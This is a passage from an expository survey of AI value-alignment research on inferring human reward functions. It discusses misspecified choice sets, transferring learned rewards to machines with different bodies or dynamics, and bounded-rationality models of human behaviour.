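In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for an equilibrium by fixing a model of how people behave and training the machine to respond to it as well as it can. Their machine helps build houses in the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the human has in mind. In simulation, it reduced the human model's building actions from about 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the house from 71 to 80 percent. Real players also needed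 significantly fewer actions with its help and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

The machine learned to interpret some actions as signals as well as steps in building. In one example, it had made the walls too tall, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this approach depends on an accurate human model, because a machine that misunderstands how people communicate may do badly with real people. The players and the machine could move, place and break blocks in the same ways, so the study doesn't test what happens when the machine has options that the human lacks.

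## Mistakes about what the human could have done

The building machine in Minecraft had the same moves as the player, so it didn't have to guess what else the player could have done. Usually a machine does have to guess. Taking tea from a trolley is evidence that a passenger likes tea if coffee was also available, but not if the coffee had run out, and a machine that sees only the cup can't tell which was the case. The Boltzmann formula always requires such a guess, because it divides by a sum over all the available options.

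### The choice set

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of human behaviour as a choice from a *choice set* C, the options the human had. A *grounding function* ψ maps each option to a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. This is needed because the reward function r is defined on trajectories, and some options, such as a push on the machine's arm, aren't trajectories. The paper then applies the Boltzmann formula, with r(ψ(c)) as the value of option c and the sum taken over C. If an option could stand for several trajectories, its value is their average reward.

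| What the machine observes | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison | The two trajectories on offer | Itself |
| A demonstration | Every trajectory the human could have shown | Itself |
| A push that corrects the machine's arm | Every push the human could have given | The planned movement, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| The state of a room | Every state the human could have brought about | All the ways of acting that end in that state, equally weighted |

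In a comparison, the choice set is known because the human saw exactly two options. In the other three rows, the machine has to assume one. Jeon and colleagues see an advantage in this, since nobody could list every possible demonstration and the human does the searching, but they warn that a wrong assumption can lead to worse inferences. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the scheme to model both demonstrations and comparisons.

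### The missing cure

On the Future of Life Institute's grant page, Russell says that the lack of a cure for cancer doesn't show indifference. His point is about choice sets, and a constructed example shows how much the choice set matters. Suppose β = 1, and the machine considers it equally likely that the human values a cure at 10 or at 0. Leaving cancer uncured is worth 0 in both cases. The machine observes that there is no cure.

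If the machine assumes that the human could have chosen a cure, the probability of this observation is 1/(1 + e¹⁰), or about 0.0045 percent, for a human who cares, and 50 percent for one who doesn't. The machine's belief that the human cares then falls from 50 percent to about 0.01 percent. If the machine knows that no cure was available, its belief stays at 50 percent, because both kinds of human would be certain to pick the only option.

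The machine can make a worse error than wrongly concluding that the human is indifferent. We can add a third possibility, that the human wants the disease to persist and values a cure at −10, and have the machine start with equal belief in all three.

| Options the machine assumes | Human wants a cure | Human is indifferent | Human wants the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 33% | 33% | 33% |
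| Leave it, cure it | 0.003% | 33% | 67% |
| Leave it, cure it, make it worse | 0.01% | 99.97% | 0.01% |

In the second row, the machine's leading hypothesis is the opposite of the truth. The third row adds an action the human really could have taken, making the disease worse, with values of −10, 0 and 10 for the three kinds of human. Because the human didn't do this, the machine drops the hypothesis that they want the disease, but it becomes almost certain that they don't care.

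A little doubt about which options the human had helps the machine a great deal. Suppose the machine considers the first two hypotheses again but allows a 1 percent chance that no cure was available. After seeing no cure, it still gives about a 2 percent probability that the human cares, which is over 200 times as much as without the doubt. If it treats ten years without a cure as ten separate choices, with a cure available in all of them or in none, that probability returns to 48 percent. An indifferent human in this model picks at random and would have cured cancer in about half of those years if a cure had been available, so ten years without one make it more likely that no cure was available.

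### Reading the state of a room

The machine in the cancer example looks at how things are and infers what people must have wanted. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm for this kind of inference. In its main example, Alice asks a household machine to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The machine can still infer that she wants the vase intact, because she has been walking around the room and would probably have broken it by now if she didn't mind doing so.

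For each candidate reward function, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present state, then looks for the reward function that makes the present state most likely. Shah and colleagues tested it in small grid environments and gave the machine the dynamics and the relevant features. The machine went around the vase. In another environment, it saw two apples in a basket near some trees and started to pick more without any instructions.

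The algorithm has to assume how long Alice had been acting, since this determines what she could have achieved. Shah and colleagues tested it with wrong durations. When it assumed far too many steps, it got worse at learning that she wanted apples, because collecting only two apples in 100 steps suggests that she doesn't care much about them, which is the cancer error in a simulation. The same assumption did no harm when the algorithm was learning about the vase, since a vase that survives for longer is stronger evidence that Alice was careful. Overestimating what people could have done therefore seems most dangerous when inferring goals they were still working towards.

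When the machine assumed too few steps, it remained uncertain about what Alice wanted, which can also be dangerous. In one room, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. Her behaviour gave no evidence about it, so the machine gave it a weight near zero and broke it on the way to its own goal. When the machine didn't know where Alice had started, it considered routes that would have taken her past the vase and left the vase alone.

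Some preferences leave no evidence of this kind. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but human effort didn't put it there. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method beyond grids by training models to simulate human actions backwards in time. From a single state, its algorithm could reproduce a particular skill in a physics simulator.

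### Five kinds of wrong choice set

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) compares errors a machine can make about the choice set, the options the human chose from. In its opening example, a supermarket has two packs of peanuts. The human notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A machine that assumes the human saw both packs infers that the human likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

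They classify the errors by how the machine's assumed choice set differs from the real one, and by whether the best option across both sets was really available to the human. They leave out cases in which the human does something outside the assumed set, because the machine could then detect its error and fall back on safe behaviour.

Freedman and colleagues ran their experiments in four gridworlds of 20 by 20 squares, with a goal in one corner and varying amounts of lava. They gave the machine the value of the goal, but not how the human valued lava or each extra step. For each class of error in each gridworld, they drew six random pairs of choice sets, giving 24 cases per class. A simulated human then demonstrated the best route in the real choice set.

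Regret here is the true reward the machine loses compared with one that knows the human's real choice set. It can be negative because a false assumption sometimes leads to a better guess.

| Class | The machine's assumed set | Did the human have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options the human lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
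| B2 | Adds options the human lacked | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every class, so most errors didn't change what the machine did. The average for B3 comes largely from a few cases with very high regret. The worst, at 24.7, accounts for half of that average. With only 24 cases per class, the experiment is better evidence that such cases can happen than of how often they do.

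In B3, the machine can infer the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues describe a human with only two routes, both long and full of lava, who picks the one with slightly less lava. The machine omits the worse route from the set it thinks the human could have taken, and includes shorter routes with less lava that the human didn't have. The human's route is the worst in that set, so the machine concludes that the human likes lava and long walks. If the machine had kept the worse route, as in B2, it would have seen that the human avoided some lava, although in their example it would still infer that the human likes long walks.

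A1 and A2 cancel out because each is the other with the two choice sets swapped. Suppose the human has a large choice set, the machine assumes a small one, and this error loses 0.3 points. If the sets are swapped, so that the small one is real and the machine assumes the large one, the human still makes the same choice because the best option is in both. The machine's error then gains 0.3 points. If both orders are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. The errors don't cancel for a designer who always assumes that the human could have done anything, since that designer makes only one of them.

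Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic error in a fifth gridworld. The human considered only routes that ended at the goal, perhaps because people take "goal" to mean the end. One route avoided the lava but ended elsewhere, so the human never considered it and demonstrated a long route through lava. The machine assumed that the human had considered and rejected the lava-free route, and its regret was 0.666.

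### Whether to assume too much or too little

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should probably assume a large choice set. This makes A2, where regret tends to be negative, more likely and B3 less likely.

The cancer example goes against this advice. The machine's assumed set contains everything the human could do, plus a cure, so this is a B2 error. Freedman and colleagues argue that a B2 error can't completely reverse the machine's belief as long as the human had more than one option, because the assumed set then contains something worse than what the human chose. But in the two-option version, the human had only one option, and the machine's belief reversed. Adding the option of making the disease worse prevented the reversal, but the machine still concluded that nobody cared.

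The advice is reasonable when the added options are worse than the human's choice. But a larger assumed set is more likely to contain an option better than anything the human had, and such options cause the harm.

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the opposite advice, that a machine unsure what the human could have done should lean toward assuming fewer options. Suppose a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee but can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of it. A machine that assumes the person could have kept the cup level concludes that they wanted to spill the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, even when the human makes no mistakes, a machine that assumes too many options can become certain of the wrong reward function. A machine that assumes too few options learns nothing in the worst case.

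Their algorithm compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler ones that the person could probably have given, such as the same movement with small slips, fewer commands or steadier commands. Most of these would spill even more coffee, so the machine infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright. In a study with 10 students and three tasks, this led to more accurate rewards and lower regret than assuming that the students could demonstrate anything. The researchers designed each task so that students couldn't show what they wanted, which favours a method that expects such limits. If somebody could hold the cup level but doesn't bother, the machine might overestimate how much they care about keeping it upright.

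The two papers also report different effects on the machine's confidence. In Jonnavittula and Losey's proof and simulations, the machine becomes overconfident when it assumes the human had more options than they did. In the gridworlds of Freedman and colleagues, A2 tended to make the machine underconfident and A1 overconfident. The proof assumes that the human never errs, so an extra option can only rule out reward functions. If the human sometimes errs, an extra option can also make the leading reward function less probable and leave the machine less sure.

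When the human lacks the best option, the average regrets slightly favour Jonnavittula and Losey. Leaving out real options gives an average regret of 0.04, while adding a better option that the human never had gives 0.228. Both averages are small compared with the variation between cases. Learning nothing is safe only if the machine is careful with things it knows nothing about, and the distant vase showed that it isn't always safe.

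### Impossible, unnoticed or too hard to find

The human may lack an option for several reasons, and the machine should respond differently to each. Some options are physically impossible for the human, such as moving smoothly with a joystick that controls one direction at a time. Others are impossible for this particular person. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) mentions budgets and access to cash, which researchers often can't see. The machine should exclude such options from the human's choice set but still consider them in its own plans, since the human may want what they couldn't do.

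Sometimes a person could have chosen an option but didn't notice it, like a shopper who misses the cheaper peanuts on a lower shelf. The machine can point out the option and watch what the person does next. But whether people notice an option can depend on what they want, since somebody who cares about price will probably look at the lower shelves. A machine that treats every oversight as an accident would ignore what the oversight may show about the person's preferences.

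The cure belongs to a third kind, because a chemist could physically mix the right compound today. Suppose one compound in a million is a cure and nobody knows which. If the machine lists that compound as an option worth 10 points, it repeats the original mistake. The human could only test a compound at random, which is worth 10/1,000,000 = 0.00001 points to somebody who cares about a cure. People who care and people who don't would decline that option almost equally often. So the choice set should list compounds separately only if the human could tell them apart. Research spending is much better evidence of whether people care, because they know they could have spent the money on something else.

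An option that the human could carry out with great effort should stay in the set, with the full effort subtracted from its value. Suppose the human knew how to make the cure, but the work would subtract 12 points. Even a human who valued the cure at 10 would usually decline to make it. With even prior odds and β = 1, seeing no cure would then lower the machine's belief that the human cares from 50 percent to only 47 percent.

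### Inferring the choice set

Economists have long faced the same problem with shoppers and travellers. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that a choice may reveal a preference, or it may depend entirely on the choice set and reveal nothing about preferences. Researchers need richer data or extra assumptions to tell these cases apart.

The difference can be large. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimates what share of a market each brand would have if every buyer considered all of them. In one market, a model that treats the choice sets as known puts brand K first with 29 percent. Allowing for unknown choice sets puts K fourth with 10 percent and raises brand O from 17 to 50 percent. The estimates also suggest that buyers who consider different brands have different preferences.

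One approach, which goes back to the economist Charles Manski in 1977, treats the choice set as unknown and adds up the probabilities over every possible set, but 30 routes across a city give more than a billion sets. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) argues that asking people what they considered doesn't solve the problem, because the options they name probably reflect what they like. It proposes using each person's past choices as a practical choice set instead.

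This is sensible for commuters, who have often tried several routes, but less useful for learning what people always avoid. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a person can either tilt a mug or turn it over completely, and β = 5, the machine has at most a 29 percent chance of seeing the worse option in 50 demonstrations. The machine also couldn't learn how Alice feels about vases from her past choices, since she never broke one.

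If the machine already knows the task, it can infer the person's limits from their behavior. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) looks for the forbidden states or actions that would make the demonstrations most likely. For example, if somebody walks a long way around an empty-looking square to reach a known destination, the machine can infer that the square was off limits. But if the machine doesn't know what the person wants, it can't rule out that they enjoyed the longer walk.

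Another approach relies less on the human's actions. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies people whose joystick or other interface limits them in ways the machine may have no information about. The machine learns how close each state in a demonstration is to the goal, then looks for faster ways to get there. On a real robot arm, it finished a pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for a machine that imitated the human. The method doesn't require information about which actions the human lacked, but it assumes that the human reached the right goal. In the case of cancer, the machine would have no such demonstration to learn from.

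## Carrying an inferred objective over to a machine with other actions

A reward function can be right for every choice the human faced and still be wrong for the choices the machine faces, because the machine has a different body or different tools. This can happen even when the machine knows exactly what the human could have done and the reward function explains everything the human did.

### Why the machine can't just copy

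Copying the human's movements would avoid the need for a reward function, but before one agent can imitate another, somebody has to decide which of their states and actions match. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn call this the *correspondence problem* in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*. In one of their examples, a dolphin imitating a human trainer raises its tail when the trainer raises a leg out of the water, because it has no legs.

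Their formal condition for a correspondence is that two agents who start in matching states and take matching actions must end up in matching states. One human action may match a sequence of machine actions. *Transfer Reinforcement Learning in Heterogeneous Action Spaces using Subgoal Mapping* (2024) gives an example in which matching single actions does not work, so a designer may have to match sequences.

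Many correspondences can satisfy this condition, so someone has to choose one. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn give the example of a person who unwraps a container without tearing the paper to get at the chocolate inside. An imitator could unwrap it just as carefully, or open it without regard for the paper. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn score an imitation with an error measure that can count the actions, the states along the way or only the end result. Counting only the actions leads to mimicry. If the measure counts only the end result, the machine can use its own methods, but it may tear paper that the human wanted to keep. So choosing the measure already requires some knowledge of what the human wants.

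Most imitation methods skip this choice. They learn which action the human takes in each state and assume the machine can take it too. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) points out that most if not all of them fail when the action sets differ, and that the assumption pushes designers towards humanoid robots.

The usual approach is to learn the human's goal and let the machine choose its own actions to achieve it. Ramachandran and Amir preferred learning reward functions to copying policies for this reason. The approach works only if the learned reward function is also correct for actions the human never took.

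### Outcomes the human never reached

Suppose a human can reach the low and middle shelves of a cupboard and usually puts the bowls on the middle one. The machine's longer arm can also reach the top shelf, from which bowls tend to fall. The human's choices show that the middle shelf is better than the low one, but they contain no information about the top shelf.

If a designer has the machine give every unfamiliar outcome a reward of 0, what the machine does can depend on which of several equally good explanations of the human's choices it infers. Rewards of 2 for the middle shelf and 1 for the low one explain those choices as well as −1 and −2 do, because only the difference between the rewards affects what the human chooses. But with the unfamiliar top shelf set to 0, the machine puts the bowls on the middle shelf under the first pair of rewards and on the top shelf under the second.

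Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even unlimited demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational human determine the reward function only up to potential shaping, redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes, and any change to the rewards of transitions the human could never reach.

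An optimal human's behavior leaves more of the reward function undetermined, because such a human never visits most of the reachable states. The rewards in those states can be almost anything, as long as leaving the usual route doesn't become better than staying on it.

Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the machine acts in the same environment with the same abilities, since it can't make those transitions either. But if the machine can reach very different states, Skalse and colleagues conclude that no guarantee is possible and the learned rewards will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's built-in biases.

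### The same values for the human, a loss for the machine

The machine can also go wrong with an action the human used all the time. In a constructed example with γ = 0.9, a human at A can either wait, which earns 0.5 and ends the task, or push an object to B and then walk to the goal, which earns 1. The table compares the true reward function with a shaped one.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
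|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Push | 0 | 9 |
| Walk from B to the goal | 1 | −9 |
| Value of pushing and then walking | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9 |

The shaped rewards come from giving B a potential of 10. Each plan has the same value in both columns, so we can't tell the two sets of rewards apart by watching this human, however long we watch.

Now suppose the machine pushes harder than the human, so the object flies off, the task ends and nobody gains anything. Under the true rewards, the machine should wait. Under the shaped rewards, it still gets 9 for pushing, so it pushes and the human loses 0.5. The shaped rewards include credit for reaching B at the moment of the push and subtract it during the walk, but here the task ends before the walk.

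Ordinary algorithms also learn rewards with the same flaw as the 9 and −9. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a straightforward version of their method learns the *advantage* of each action, which is the action's value minus the state's value. For an optimal human in the push example, the advantage is 0 for pushing and for walking, and 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 for waiting. A machine that maximises these rewards also pushes, because 0 is more than −0.4.

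Attaching the reward to the result of the push doesn't solve the problem. The 9 points then belong to a push that ends at B, but the machine's push ends somewhere else. The human never made such a push, so the demonstrations don't determine the reward for it.

Even a small change in the odds can matter. In the earlier example, the human's dishwasher jams one time in ten, so adding 1 point for a successful run and subtracting 9 for a jam leaves the average reward unchanged. If the machine's dishwasher jams two times in ten, the same change lowers the average reward of a run by 1 point (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1). If the two numbers are a thousand times larger, the average falls by 1,000 points, and the change still can't be detected from the human's behaviour.

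Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. For every state and action where the machine's dynamics differ from the human's, even slightly, we can pick any expected reward, and some reward function will produce it while fitting the human's behaviour perfectly. The theorem requires rewards that depend on the next state, and it shows only that such reward functions exist. An algorithm biased towards small rewards would probably not return one that assigns thousands of points to a jam. The push example is more worrying in practice because Fu and colleagues' algorithm did learn advantages.

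### Rewards that belong to states

Fu and colleagues solve this by making the learned reward depend only on the current state. The machine then gets credit only for where things end up, not for pushing. This also works for actions the human doesn't have, as long as they lead to states whose rewards the machine has learned.

Their guarantee has two main conditions. The true reward must also depend only on the state, and the human's environment must link all the states. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of links count too. Under these conditions, any state-only reward function that explains the human's policy equals the true one plus a constant, so it gives the right policy under any dynamics. (In a task that the machine can end early, even the constant matters. If every extra step costs a point, the machine will hurry to finish.)

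The push example fails the second condition. A state-only reward of 0.5 for having waited, 9 for being at B and −9 for being at the goal still gives pushing and walking a value of 0.9. With this reward, a machine that could stop at B would stay there. The human had to walk on from B, so their actions don't show whether B or the goal is better. If the human could also have stayed at B, walking on would have shown that the goal was better.

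The theorem also assumes that the machine knows the human's policy in every state, so it doesn't help with the top shelf. And it excludes people who care how something is done. In the kitchen, the human minds the noise of the dishwasher, which is a penalty on an action. A designer could add "noisy evening" to the state description, but would have to know beforehand that noise matters.

Fu and colleagues tested the idea on simulated tasks with programs as demonstrators. In one task, they moved the wall in a small maze, and the machine then had to find its way through. Only their state-only method reached the goal consistently. The other inverse reinforcement learning methods learned rewards for following the old route, which was now blocked.

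In the other task, they trained a four-legged "ant" to run forwards, then changed its body by shrinking and disabling its two front legs. Training with the true reward gave this damaged ant a score of 315.5. With the learned state-only reward, it turned to face forwards, crawled on its hind legs and scored 130.3. The copied policy scored −58.8. So the learned reward produced a sensible new way of moving, but less than half the score achieved with the true reward.

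Restricting rewards to depend only on states can also lower performance when there is no transfer. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the version whose rewards could depend on actions.

### Watching the human in more than one environment

If the reward has to depend on actions, the machine can instead watch the same human under different dynamics. Suppose that in a second version of the push example, the human's push reaches B only half the time and otherwise loses the object. Pushing is now worth 0.45 under the true reward, so a sensible human waits. Under the shaped rewards, pushing would be worth 9 + 0.45 × (−9) = 4.95, so the human would be expected to push.

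Let p be the reward for pushing and w the reward for the walk, and keep waiting at 0.5. If the human is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, unlimited observations give

p + 0.9w = 0.9 in the first environment, and
p + 0.45w = 0.45 in the second.

The only solution is p = 0 and w = 1, the true rewards. The machine now knows not to push.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general result, which goes back to Cao and colleagues in 2021 and Rolland and colleagues in 2022. It concerns a human whose policy balances reward against randomness, much like a Boltzmann-rational one, and rewards that depend on the state and action but not on the next state. Redistribution between outcomes is then impossible, so one environment determines the reward up to potential shaping. Two environments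 determine it up to a constant if and only if

rank [E − γP₀, E − γP₁] = 2|S| − 1.

P₀ and P₁ are the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments, |S| is the number of states, and E is a table that maps each state–action pair to its state. The columns of E − γP₀ span all the shaping that is harmless in the first environment, and the columns of E − γP₁ span all the shaping that is harmless in the second. The condition means that only a constant is harmless in both.

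This result assumes perfect knowledge of the human's policy, and it can be misleading with real data. Suppose the push reaches B 99 percent of the time in the second environment. Two different equations still determine p and w, but the true value of pushing is now 0.891, and the shaped rewards give 0.981. With β = 1, the human pushes 59.7 percent of the time under the true rewards and 61.8 percent under the shaped ones. The machine would need to see about two thousand choices to tell the difference.

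Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a case in which the machine learns the negative of the human's true reward. There are two states, and the human wants to be in the second. The machine observes the human in two environments that satisfy the rank condition, but in both, the human's actions barely affect what happens next, so the reversed reward explains the behaviour almost perfectly. In a third environment, where an action lets the machine leave the second state, a machine that maximises the reversed reward earns 5 points out of a possible 9.5.

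They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ between the two sets of harmless shaping, ignoring the constants that the sets always share. If the learned reward explains the human's behaviour in both environments to within an error ε, the loss in any other environment is at most

ε / (C·sin²(θ/2)),

where C depends on the problem. For small angles, halving the angle makes the bound four times as large. C can also be extremely small. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than the weight on randomness, two of the factors in their formula alone multiply the error by about 8 × 10¹⁵. The theorem is more useful for choosing environments than for calculating how many demonstrations are enough.

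They also prove that, in a single environment, the learned reward transfers with limited loss if the machine's dynamics are close enough to the human's, with closeness again measured by an angle. A machine that differs only slightly from the human is therefore relatively safe, whereas under Skalse and colleagues' theorem any difference could make the transfer unsafe. The results don't conflict because Skalse and colleagues allow rewards that depend on the next state.

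Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour simulated two demonstrators crossing a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. They then tested the reward learned from these demonstrations in a south wind, and on a calm grid where each command moved the machine in a different direction from before. The learned rewards transferred better when stronger winds made the two training environments more different.

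These guarantees cover a machine whose actions have different effects from the human's, but not actions that have no human counterpart. For example, if the human can't fly, a reward function defined on state-action pairs has no entry for flying, and changing the environment won't provide one unless the change lets the human fly.

### Choosing where to watch

Demonstrations take people's time, so it helps to choose the environments well. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose an algorithm that first cycles through all the available environments and then collects each new demonstration in the one expected to be most informative. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the degree of randomness in the human's choices is also known.

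Under these assumptions, the loss in the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. In any other environment, there may be a further loss that more demonstrations can't remove, caused by parts of the reward that affect the best policy there but never affect the human's behaviour in any available environment. The part of the reward that concerns the top shelf is an example if the human can't reach that shelf in any available cupboard. The designer can reduce this loss only by adding a different environment, such as a lower cupboard.

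Villin and colleagues tested several methods on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations, either from a training set of ten environments or from just one of them, and then tested it in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100, for training sets whose environments all differ about equally and for sets that mix similar and very different environments.

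| Method | Equally different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Infers rewards, chooses environments from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Infers rewards, cycles and then chooses | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Infers rewards, only cycles | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Infers rewards from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copies behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the machine had seen the demonstrator in only one environment, inferring rewards did worse than copying the demonstrator. In these tests, reward functions transferred better than policies only when the machine had seen the demonstrator in several environments, which counts against the usual argument that they transfer better in general. The demonstrators were programs that fitted the algorithm's assumptions exactly, so real people would probably be harder to learn from.

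In a second test with 100 random mazes, the algorithm chose the mazes from the start and did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes with no route to any goal. A demonstrator who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the places within reach are equally good. Limits on the human's actions can therefore be informative if the machine knows about them.

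Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study the case where the designer knows in advance which environment the machine will work in. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they solve the equations for the human's environment and the machine's together, because estimating the reward first and then planning with it carries any error in the estimate over into the plan. They prove that the joint method removes the main effect of errors in the human's environment, and a test in a sepsis simulator supported its advantage over the two-step method. According to Villin and colleagues, the guarantee requires demonstrations that cover the situations the machine will meet, so it doesn't help with outcomes that the human never reached.

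### Experiments with different bodies

Engineers first approached transfer between different bodies by matching the effects of actions. *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, by Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues, presents JABBERWOCKY, a system that uses recorded human demonstrations to generate matching actions for differently built robots. The designer chooses how to measure a match and how finely to divide the task.

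Later work tried to learn the match from data. *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an experiment that transferred the skill of pressing a button from a robot arm with three links to an arm with four. The method first compared the two arms on easier tasks (reaching a target, pushing a block and inserting a peg) to find a common description of their states. Transfer worked best when it used all three tasks. This approach needs tasks that both bodies can already do, so it can't establish a match for anything that only one of them can do.

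*Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space* (2019) describes a new home robot that learns from an older model with fewer actions. The new robot can switch between imitating the old one and pursuing an occasional external reward. The reward corrects the robot when imitation would lead it to act badly, but somebody has to provide that reward, which is the hard part of value alignment.

Besides studying people limited by their controls, Li and colleagues simulated demonstrators with limited movement. Some could move only north, south, east or west, and others could make movements only a tenth as large as the machine's. In the navigation task, a planner found the shortest path for the limited demonstrator, and the machine then looked for a shorter one using its full range of actions. These simulations are good tests of whether a machine can improve on a human's route, but they don't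 test whether it can judge outcomes the human couldn't reach, because the demonstrator and the machine had the same goal and could both reach it.

Recent work often starts from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. *Human-to-Robot Transfer via Bridging Representation and Action Space in VLAs* (2026) tests whether such a model can learn new objects and skills from human demonstrations. Putting human and robot movements into a shared action space was not enough for new skills. With human data only, the base model scored 36 and 22 on two skills humans had demonstrated, and 0 on a task from the robot's own training data. The full method separates a shared description of the skill from the movements a particular body uses to perform it. It transferred both skills and raised the score on the robot's own task to 81. The tests with new objects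 each had only 20 attempts under familiar conditions and 10 under unfamiliar ones, so small differences in those results don't mean much.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) represents the human's intention as a short computer program instead of a reward function. After one to three demonstrations, a vision-language model generates candidate programs, such as one for putting the utensils in the pot upright, in order of size. A planner then scores how rational the demonstrations would have been if each program were the true intention, using Boltzmann formulas for both the choice of plan and the movements. The model revises the candidates using these scores. In a new scene, the planner runs the best program and computes new movements.

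This raised the success rate on two-dimensional puzzles and a real robot arm by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 points with three, compared with methods that plan with a similar model but don't score rationality. The programs specify results and constraints, so they don't reward a push that achieves nothing. But many programs can fit the same few demonstrations, and the system relies on the model's common sense to choose between them. That might be enough to keep the bowls off the top shelf, though the choice would come from the model's assumptions about people in general, not from anything it had learned from this human.

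The demonstrations in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* include a robot's joint positions, and the tests changed the objects and layouts but not the robot's body. In principle, a designer could give the inferred program to a planner for another machine. The planner in the study can only pick things up, move them and put them down, so the experiments don't show whether an inferred program would still be safe on a machine that can also throw.

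## Models of a human with limited time, memory and attention

People usually make mistakes for a reason, such as running out of time, forgetting something, looking only a little way ahead or overlooking what is in front of them. The Boltzmann formula treats all mistakes as random. A machine that models the reason for a mistake can often still work out what the human wanted.

### Rational, limited or biased

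In a hypothetical example, a traveller on a platform has one minute to choose a train. She can take her usual train, worth 5 to her, without thinking. Reading the departure board takes 20 seconds and would lead her to a train worth 7. Comparing every connection on her phone would lead her to the best train, worth 10, but would take five minutes.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) compares several standards for judging such a choice. One is *perfect rationality*, which means always taking the action with the highest expected value, given what one has observed so far. A perfectly rational traveller would board the best train at once. Nobody can do this outside trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time. If the traveller does the full comparison, she finds the right train four minutes after it has left. The paper's example is a chess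 program that picks the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

They propose *bounded optimality* instead. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program

l* = argmax V(l, M, E),

where l ranges over the programs that its hardware M can run, and V is the expected value of running l on M in the environments E. When there is a known deadline and a fixed set of ways to decide, they prove that the best program is the best single way that finishes in time. The traveller should read the board. If there is no deadline but every second of delay loses c points, the best program is the one with the highest value after subtracting the delay. At 0.15 points a second, reading the board is worth 7 − 3 = 4, so she should take her usual train.

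Bounded optimality is a standard for whole programs, not individual decisions. The program that chooses a commuter's morning trains best over a year may still choose the wrong train on some days.

*Resource rationality* is the hypothesis that people think and act rationally, subject to limits on their time, memory and attention. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) summarise Lieder and Griffiths's 2020 version this way in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. A psychologist who accepts this hypothesis would predict that the traveller reads the board when it is worth the effort and otherwise doesn't.

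A plain *bias* is a consistent error that no such limit explains. Suppose the traveller reads the whole board and then takes the first train listed, even when she has seen a faster one further down. She has already made the effort of reading the board, so the error doesn't save her any.

All of these travellers might want the same thing. If the machine sees one of them take the usual train and assumes she is perfectly rational, it must conclude that no other train suits her better. But it can conclude very little about her preferences if it knows that she had only ten seconds and a phone to choose a train.

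Limits on memory can mislead the machine in the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players scores more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both betray. If perfectly rational players know how many rounds they will play, their only equilibrium strategy is to betray. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman showing that players with limited memory can reach an equilibrium in which they almost always cooperate. A machine that watched them cooperate and assumed they had unlimited memory would probably conclude that they cared about each other's scores.

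### What the Boltzmann formula charges for

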